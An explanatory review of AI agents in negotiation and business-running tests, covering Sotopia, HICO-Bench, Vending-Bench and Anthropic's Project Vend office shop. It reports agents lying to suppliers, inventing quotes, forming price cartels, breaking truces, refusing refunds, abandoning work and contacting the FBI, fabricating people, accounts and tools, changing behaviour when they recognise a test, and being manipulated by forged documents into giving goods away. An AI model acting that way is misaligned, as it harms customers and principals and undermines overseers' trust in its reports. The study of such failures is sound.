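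The other task was haggling over second-hand goods. Mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts, even though they could see the other side's target. The scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the agents, which tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. With targets as far apart as $454 and $610, leaving may well be sensible. The scripts' high scores are therefore weak evidence of bargaining skill, because no one in a script has to be persuaded.

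The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 episodes made from such scripts, then tested it in live conversations. Its deal rate in haggling rose from 30% to 93%, and its overall goal score rose to 7.93. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name a friend early, but in live conversation the name was only a guess. *Is this the real life?* concludes that the model had probably learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate.

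A model's ability to write a convincing negotiation is thus poor evidence that it could conduct one. This is true of scripts, and probably also of a sample dialogue that a user requests before trusting an agent with a real purchase. The experiment covered only two models of an earlier generation, so the size of the gap between writing and conducting a negotiation is unknown for the models of late 2026.

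### Forty episodes with the same person

An ordinary Sotopia task ends after one conversation, but people deal with the same colleagues and relatives for years. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put pairs of characters through 40 consecutive episodes, with new goals each time. Some episodes were related to earlier ones. For example, a character might have to ask for a charity donation from someone who had already given to another charity.

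One study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 over a series of episodes. At first, each agent received the full text of all its earlier episodes. Goal scores and believability fell for all three models as the episodes went on, and GPT-4o did worst. Agents confused their current goal with an old one, or themselves with the other character. People who played against a model in the same set-up kept scoring well.

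Part of the fall in believability comes from a harsh scoring formula. Goel and Zhu noticed that GPT-4 was overrating believability in the later episodes, so they added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or continuing to talk after both goals were settled. Each fault took 5 points off a score out of 10, so a character with two faults scored zero. The goal scores had no such penalty, so their decline is the stronger result.

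The researchers then replaced the full text of each episode with a summary of 200 to 300 words. Each summary covered what had happened, which negotiating techniques had worked, and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed close to perfect scores, and Llama 3.1 declined much less. The original failure therefore came largely from difficulty handling very long text, which newer models do better.

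However, an agent could do well in most of these episodes without remembering anything. Goel and Zhu therefore ended the sequence with five harder, handwritten scenarios that an agent could solve only by using something from earlier episodes. Every model's goal score dropped sharply when these began, while people's scores held steady.

The summaries were written to contain the sort of information these scenarios called for, so this looks like the pattern in the car and grocery negotiations, where agents had useful facts and did little with them. The evidence here is weaker, though, because there were only five scenarios and a summary may have left out the one detail that mattered. An agent that deals with the same supplier every week needs this ability, and a test made of separate conversations can't measure it.

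### How well model judges agree with people

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores against those of human raters on about 200 episodes. The table gives the correlations between the two.

| Dimension | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
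| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4 thus judged goal completion reasonably well but most other dimensions poorly. Even for goal completion, where the correlation was 0.71, its scores explained only about half of the variation in human scores. That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of episodes, but not to determine whether a particular conversation went well.

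People don't fully agree on these questions either, so no judge could match all of their ratings exactly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the human raters reached 0.50 across all dimensions and 0.38 on goals, after the researchers merged the scores into five bands.

When GPT-4 and people scored a conversation differently, GPT-4 usually gave the higher score. It doesn't appear to have favoured its own conversations in the goal scores, where it put itself 1.2 points ahead of GPT-3.5 and people put it 2.1 points ahead. It seems to have overrated GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 most.

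A judge can also become less reliable when models are trained to score well with it. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) reports that model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction. The judge also varies between studies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, while *One Model, All Roles* (2026) used GPT-5-Chat. An 8 from one judge may not be equivalent to an 8 from another, and the agreement measured for GPT-4 in 2023 does not apply to either of these newer judges.

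### Do judges reward pleasant talk?

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HICO-Bench, which measures how often a highly rated conversation ends in a bad plan. It consists of 180 everyday scenarios adapted from Sotopia's. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. A reply such as "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind, but it is wrong if Maya can present and only wants someone to review her slides.

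Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether a particular person can attend. No plan is right in both versions, so an agent that always makes the same generous offer must fail at least one. After the conversation, each agent separately writes down what it thinks they agreed. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan meets both sides' private conditions. A model judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for instance that neither agent claimed authority it didn't have. A conversation counts as a verified success if it passes both checks.

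Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 240 tasks each and also collected Sotopia's usual ratings. Here are seven of the models.

| Model | Goal score | Plan works | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.52 | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |
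| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |

Across the thirteen models, 36% of conversations with a goal score of 8 or more were not verified successes. Twelve of the thirteen averaged above 9 for goal completion, so the score barely distinguishes them now. GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash for goal completion, but its conversations were verified successes far less often.

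The objection is therefore largely right, at least about tasks with a checkable answer. A judge's ratings are unreliable mainly as a measure of how often an agent succeeds. They still put models in roughly the right order, since the published averages for the thirteen models give a rank correlation of 0.78 between goal score and verified success.

The partner also caused some of the failures. Every model played against Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the thirteen, and an agent that did everything right would still fail if Qwen3-8B wrote down the wrong plan. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably do better than 81% with a more capable partner, but the judge was still wrong to give high marks to plans that failed. The second check also relies on a model judge. In a small trial, that judge agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases, while the program's verdicts agreed with them every time.

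### Is agreement the same as success?

Judges also seem to give a lot of credit for reaching an agreement. In the task with the $14 target, ten buyers in the tool-call format opened with a low bid and ended up paying $14.50 to $16, above their target. The judge still gave them average goal scores of 8.0 for Qwen and 8.2 for DeepSeek. Two buyers in the ordinary format also opened low but left without buying, and they scored 3.

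In another task from the same study, a character invites someone on a weekend trip. The invitation failed every time in every format. The tool-call format still raised the inviter's goal score, apparently because it more often led to a concrete plan to travel together later.

These scores are defensible. Someone who wants an item for about $14 may well prefer paying $15 to going home without it, and a later trip is better than none. The instructions in Sotopia's sales penalise only prices that miss the target by a lot. But when a goal has no walk-away point, nobody can say when leaving would have been better. A judge that favours agreement will then rate an agent highly for a habit of making deals that costs its principal money.

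Chen and colleagues also had their models buy goods from Craigslist listings. A program calculated the result from the price, as in the bargaining games described earlier, so no judge was needed. With reasoning on and in the ordinary format, Qwen reached a deal in 92% of the negotiations and DeepSeek in 97%, but Qwen got the price down to its target or below in only 13% and DeepSeek in only 7%.

### Goals that belong to a character

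An agent in Sotopia pursues a goal that a researcher wrote for an invented person, such as an art student who wants a low price on a phone, so a poor score may show only that the model did not try hard to reach that goal. Any agent that works for someone else also pursues an assigned goal. Microsoft Research's SocialReasoning-Bench (2026) tests this role more directly by having agents negotiate for a user against a counterparty with its own goals and private information. The people who played Sotopia-hard also had invented characters and assigned goals, but they pursued those goals more persistently than GPT-4 did.

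Sotopia instructs the model to pursue its goal in a way that fits the character's personality and keeps the conversation natural. A model playing a caring, accommodating person might therefore give way because the part requires it, and the judge would record a failure to reach the goal. *Is this the real life?* partly checked for this by repeating its comparison using characters that had only a name. GPT-3.5 then scored 6.94 as separate agents, 7.64 as mindreaders and 8.44 as a script writer, almost the same as before. Personality therefore doesn't explain why the agents did worse than the scripts, though it may still explain why a particular character gave in.

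## Simulated businesses that bargain with suppliers and rivals

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the two founders of Andon Labs, introduced the simulated vending-machine business mentioned earlier. Each step in running the business is easy, and they wanted to find out whether a model could keep taking the right steps over weeks or months of simulated time.

### Running the machine

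The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them to ask about products and prices. If the email address is real, GPT-4o writes a reply using information about that company from the web. The agent orders by email, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later. It then directs a second agent, which stands in for an on-site worker, to load the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

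A program works out each product's daily sales, roughly as

$$\text{sales} \approx q_0\left(1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)m,$$

where $p$ is the agent's price, $p_0$ a reference price, $q_0$ the usual sales at that price, and $\varepsilon$ a negative number that shows how strongly customers react to a change. The multiplier $m$ covers the weekday, season, weather and range of products. The agent sees none of these numbers.

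Suppose an agent sells 10 cans a day at $2 each, and the price elasticity $\varepsilon$ is −1.5. At $2.40 it would sell 7. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit is $10 at the $2 price and $9.80 at $2.40. If each can costs $1.50, the profit is $5 at $2 and $6.30 at $2.40. An agent that overpays its supplier by 50 cents a can therefore loses over a third of its profit, even if it raises its own price to $2.40.

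The agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it has tools for keeping notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock valued at cost.

### How the early models broke down

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in early 2025. One person also did the task once, for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had.

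| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock of each product and found that sales rose at weekends, which the person never discovered. In its worst run, it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered when the goods were still on their way, so the worker had nothing to load. It concluded that the business was failing and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, then refused to do any more work, although it still had $476.

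Most of the failures began when the agent received an email with an expected delivery date and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. After making this mistake, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually threatened legal action with one second's notice. After a similar mistake, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so it carried out none of them.

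The first error in these runs was a wrong belief about the stock, not a knowing-doing gap. Giving up was the more serious failure. The agents had a tool for checking the storeroom, and using it again later in the day would have corrected the error. These models could presumably have explained that a late delivery is no reason to close a shop, though Backlund and Petersson did not ask them.

A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. These are averages of a few very uneven runs, so they only rule out the simple explanation that an agent fails once its memory is full.

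In another variation, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because without the fee it tended to skip repeatedly to the next day instead of working. It did poorly partly because it did not pursue the goal.

### Dishonest suppliers and rival machines

Andon Labs later ran real vending machines, including the office shop that Anthropic describes as the logical next step after the simulation. It used what it learned to build a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, later in 2025. Some suppliers in the new version quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. Even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can, so the agent has to haggle or look elsewhere. Deliveries may be late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders and runs the machine for a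 full simulated year. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

In the Arena, a multi-player version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score.

The table shows average final balances in the solo test and the month by which Andon Labs had tested each model. The February figures for the GPT and Gemini models come from BusinessDay, and the November ones from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the latest results. The other figures are Andon Labs' own.

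| Model | Tested by | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
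| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The best score doubled between February and November. According to Andon Labs, the leading models keep working at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Early models did much less as the months went by. The person's $844 came from a shorter, easier test that was scored differently, so it can't serve as a benchmark here.

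Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small differences mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also lists scores, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

### Claude Opus 5 in July 2026

Andon Labs published its findings on Claude Opus 5 on July 29, 2026, and TechCrunch reported them the same day. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report. In the Arena, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had neighbouring vending machines on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. They emailed each other under human names, and each knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also send complaints to a management address. The replies said that management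 might or might not act, and it never did.

All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Undercutting is tempting because it can nearly double a seller's profit for a while. Suppose two sellers compete for customers who want 100 bottles a day and buy from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each seller sells 50 bottles and makes $32.50 a day. If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 100 and makes $64, until the other matches the price and each makes $32.

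Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said to Sol that the move was competitive, not fraudulent, and that it wouldn't report the move. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

Opus 5 was the worst at keeping agreements across all the runs. It broke 11 truces with rivals, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers, and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. Andon Labs later reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games.

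At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. Agents in the earlier tests also failed to act on what they knew, but their principals lost money as a result. Here the agent was pursuing its principal's profit when it ignored a rule that protects customers.

Opus 5 earned its top score of $11,182 in the solo test, which has no rivals to collude with, so the cartels can't have contributed to it. TechFeed reports that in an Arena round on July 24 it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model may be honest in most conversations but still lie when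 it has a year to maximise a bank balance.

### Whether lying paid

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs uses a strict definition of a lie. In its September tests, it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This method is more reliable than asking a model judge for its opinion, which is how PieArena measured lie rates.

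Some lies clearly brought a discount. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought over 500 units a month exclusively from them. According to the website Claude World, it had been ordering from competitors, but it got a 40% price cut. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and the current supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price. The new supplier matched the false figure.

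A few discounts may not determine a whole year's result, though, and lying did not consistently go with higher final balances. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it finished more than $4,300 ahead of Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, made about $1,100 less than Astra. It also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

Dishonest models could also do badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 lied about a rival distributor's quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Yet it underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to *Andon Labs*, Distill Intelligence's summary of the company's posts.

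Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception towards suppliers or rivals seen in earlier Claude models, though it still joined some cartels. It scored much lower than previous Opus models, partly because it fell for scam suppliers.

Lying was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. These comparisons can't show how much lying affects a score, because the models differ in many other ways. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without an instruction to tell the truth.

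### From too little effort to too much

In early 2025, a Claude model running a vending machine gave up over a late delivery. By July 2026, another Claude model, Opus 5, was organising cartels to raise its profit. GPT-4o mini let days pass without acting, which may be because it didn't treat the assigned goal as its own, but that explanation doesn't fit Opus 5.

The instructions probably explain part of this conduct. They say that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and mention no other aim. For the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena's instructions also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's work. Cheating customers is consistent with the wording of such instructions, but a person hired to run a shop on these terms would normally assume that fraud was not allowed. GPT-6 Astra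 made more money than Opus 5 in the same solo test, and did so without lying. A real company would also have to pay for a cartel if the authorities found out, a cost that the balance at the end of one year does not include.

This conduct appears in more than one company's simulation. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of small firms, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web.

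Unlike Opus 5, its successor Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. It also earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the solo test. Some new models are still weak bargainers. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled poorly and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods.

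### Models that recognise the test

An agent may act differently when it recognizes that its suppliers and customers are simulated. Fable 5.2 clearly recognized this, and it correctly recalled from Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description of the test lists both kinds of event.

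This suspicion may have made Fable 5.2 too cautious to place large orders. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's poor result to its unwillingness to take risks, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things. It might have earned more than $9,628 in a business it believed was real, but how much more is unknown.

A small experiment outside the business setting suggests that knowing it is being tested can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, so peralice calls the comparison very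 tentative.

The evidence for Opus 5 is less direct. In Anthropic's own audits, researchers checked models' internal activity for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. They found such signs in 32% of transcripts from Opus 5, 36% from Opus 5.5 and 43% from Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

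The vending results could make Opus 5 look either less or more honest than it would be in a real business. If it took the Arena for a game, it may have treated lying as part of the play, and would be more honest with a real wholesaler. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment, its conduct in a real business could be worse than anything Andon Labs recorded.

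## Project Vend: a shop run by a model for real customers

In Vending-Bench, an equation determines how much customers buy, and no customer can talk the agent into a discount. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where staff could send it messages, including requests for discounts. Anthropic published *Project Vend*, its report on the first month, in June 2025.

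### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in March and April 2025 under the name Claudius. Under its instructions, it was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could sell products other than snacks.

Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It had an email tool for ordering stock and hiring Andon Labs staff by the hour to fill the shelves. The customers and goods were real, but the tool could not send emails outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

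One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online in the US for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting the offer would have pleased the customer and earned about $85, so eagerness to please doesn't explain the reply. Claudius probably treated the offer as an ordinary stock suggestion and missed the profit.

The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. The demand began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius had a search tool but quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and it sold some of them at a loss.

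Claudius also seldom took demand into account when setting prices. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Staff talked the model into issuing many discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Nearly every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, so it effectively lowered prices across the whole shop. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents.

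Claudius promised to end discount codes but broke the promise within days. It may have failed to act on a decision it still knew about, which would be a knowing-doing gap, or it may have lost the decision. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, so the plan may no longer have been in the text that the model could see. Even then, Claudius presumably still had its instruction to make a profit, which was itself a reason to refuse the next request for a discount.

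Claudius did some things well. When an employee asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It took up another employee's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order. It also turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances, although the staff tried hard to get it to misbehave. The same staff talked it into discounts, and the difference may be that the model learned firm limits on harm in training but not on prices.

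Claudius also behaved strangely in ways unrelated to prices. On March 31, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after it noticed that it was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting in which security had explained the episode as a joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

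### Happy Hour

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had used six models, served over 500 people and taken more than $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. The agents commonly made the mistake of giving discounts after being explicitly told not to, so better instructions alone would not have fixed the problem.

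One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a Happy Hour at which everything cost $1. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1, and a second customer asked to put $1,000 into the same offer. The agent first misread this as a request for $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have lost the shop nothing. When the customer told it to recalculate, it agreed to $50,000 of credit and let him pay the $1,000 out of it, which left him with $49,000 for free. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

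Someone then asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense. The agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. This is better evidence of a knowing-doing gap than Claudius's discount policy, because the agent could do the calculation and did it as soon as someone asked.

The agent may also have been pursuing a different goal by then. A customer had asked it to include trust and business scores in every message, and it used them to rate whoever it was answering. Andon Labs says the agent seemed far more focused on these scores than on profit. It gave a business score of 10 out of 10 to the customer who was costing it $49,000. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible, helped keep it on track.

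Almost all the deception that Andon Labs found in the office shops consisted of agents making something up to satisfy the person asking, whereas Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to get lower prices. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and stood by the claim when an employee challenged it. When asked who made sure prices were fair, the small open model gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team and then named its members.

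Preventing some of the losses would have required better software. The agents saw only the display names of the people writing to them on Slack. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person had to approve every purchase.

### The second phase

Anthropic published *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the second phase, in December. The shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and it now had two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

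The inventory system now showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before it bought anything. New instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that helped most. A second agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some of the tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them.

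As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to say why, because the model, tools, instructions and range of goods all changed within a few months. Anthropic also says that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so Claudius could have given fewer discounts without getting any better at refusing them.

### A manager with the same weakness

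Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a private Slack channel. In one message, Cash demanded that all financial decisions go through it and banned prices with a margin below 50%. (The same message put the distance to its $15,000 revenue target about $64 too low.)

| Kind of generosity | Change after the manager arrived |
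|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The apparent success in the first two rows may not have saved the shop money, because a discount costs it part of the price, while a refund costs all of it. In an invented example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $1 and 20 refunds of $4 each month bears a total cost of $180. With 80% fewer discounts and three times the refunds, the cost would rise to $260. Some of the shop's extra refunds may reflect higher sales, but Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money in spite of its manager. Cash's rule covered prices but did not mention refunds, which may be why the generosity shifted to refunds.

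Cash turned down over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved more than 800, or roughly eight in every nine. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund.

A second check helps only if the checker catches the cases that the first agent gets wrong. The chance that an unreasonable request succeeds is

$$\Pr(\text{granted}) = \Pr(\text{Claudius agrees}) \times \Pr(\text{Cash approves} \mid \text{Claudius agrees}).$$

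Suppose each agent alone would grant 30% of unreasonable requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% of such requests would get past both. But Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic reports that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A story that persuaded Claudius was likely to persuade Cash too. If Cash approved 90% of the unreasonable requests that Claudius passed on, 27% would succeed, compared with 30% without a manager.

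The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes came in to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions stopped this. Clothius was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division between its work and Claudius's.

### Onions and an election

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and the fixed price. If onions rose to 80 cents, the shop would owe $60, and if they fell to 50 cents, it would receive $60. A colleague then told the agents that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans contracts like this, and Cash cancelled the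 plan.

Many human shopkeepers would not know about that law either. But neither agent asked why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions, which is more telling. A manager responsible for the finances could have turned the deal down without knowing the law.

Claudius also ran a vote on a name for the new manager. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, apparently mistaking a vote on the manager's name for a vote on who the manager should be. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Cash.

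When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company offered it to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished in To Vima, covers three weeks from mid-November 2025. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty. Stern stocked the shelves and recorded what was on them.

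The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the original office shop. It was strict while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a digest of a Futurism report, quotes it telling one journalist, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions". After nearly 70 journalists joined the channel, it gradually became less strict.

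Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat. Barry had made up the rule, but when he demanded that Claudius stop charging, it cut every price to zero.

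Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. According to Briefly, Claudius could only place orders of up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation costs several times that, so a person presumably also approved it and shares responsibility for the loss.

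After a week, Anthropic switched to a second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as manager. Cash ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with forged documents. One described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. Another was a set of minutes in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

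The forgery worked against Cash, the manager, because it attacked Cash's authority to make rules, so a rule about margins offered no protection. Cash also had no independent source of information in this exchange. It heard about the board's supposed decision from Claudius, which already believed it, and then asked Claudius how to interpret it.

In Liu's tests, even small open models were hardly affected when the other side of a negotiation cited invented company policies. In the newsroom, the false rules were presented as coming from the organisation that hosted the shop. An agent should obey real rules from its host, so Claudius's mistake was not checking whether these were real.

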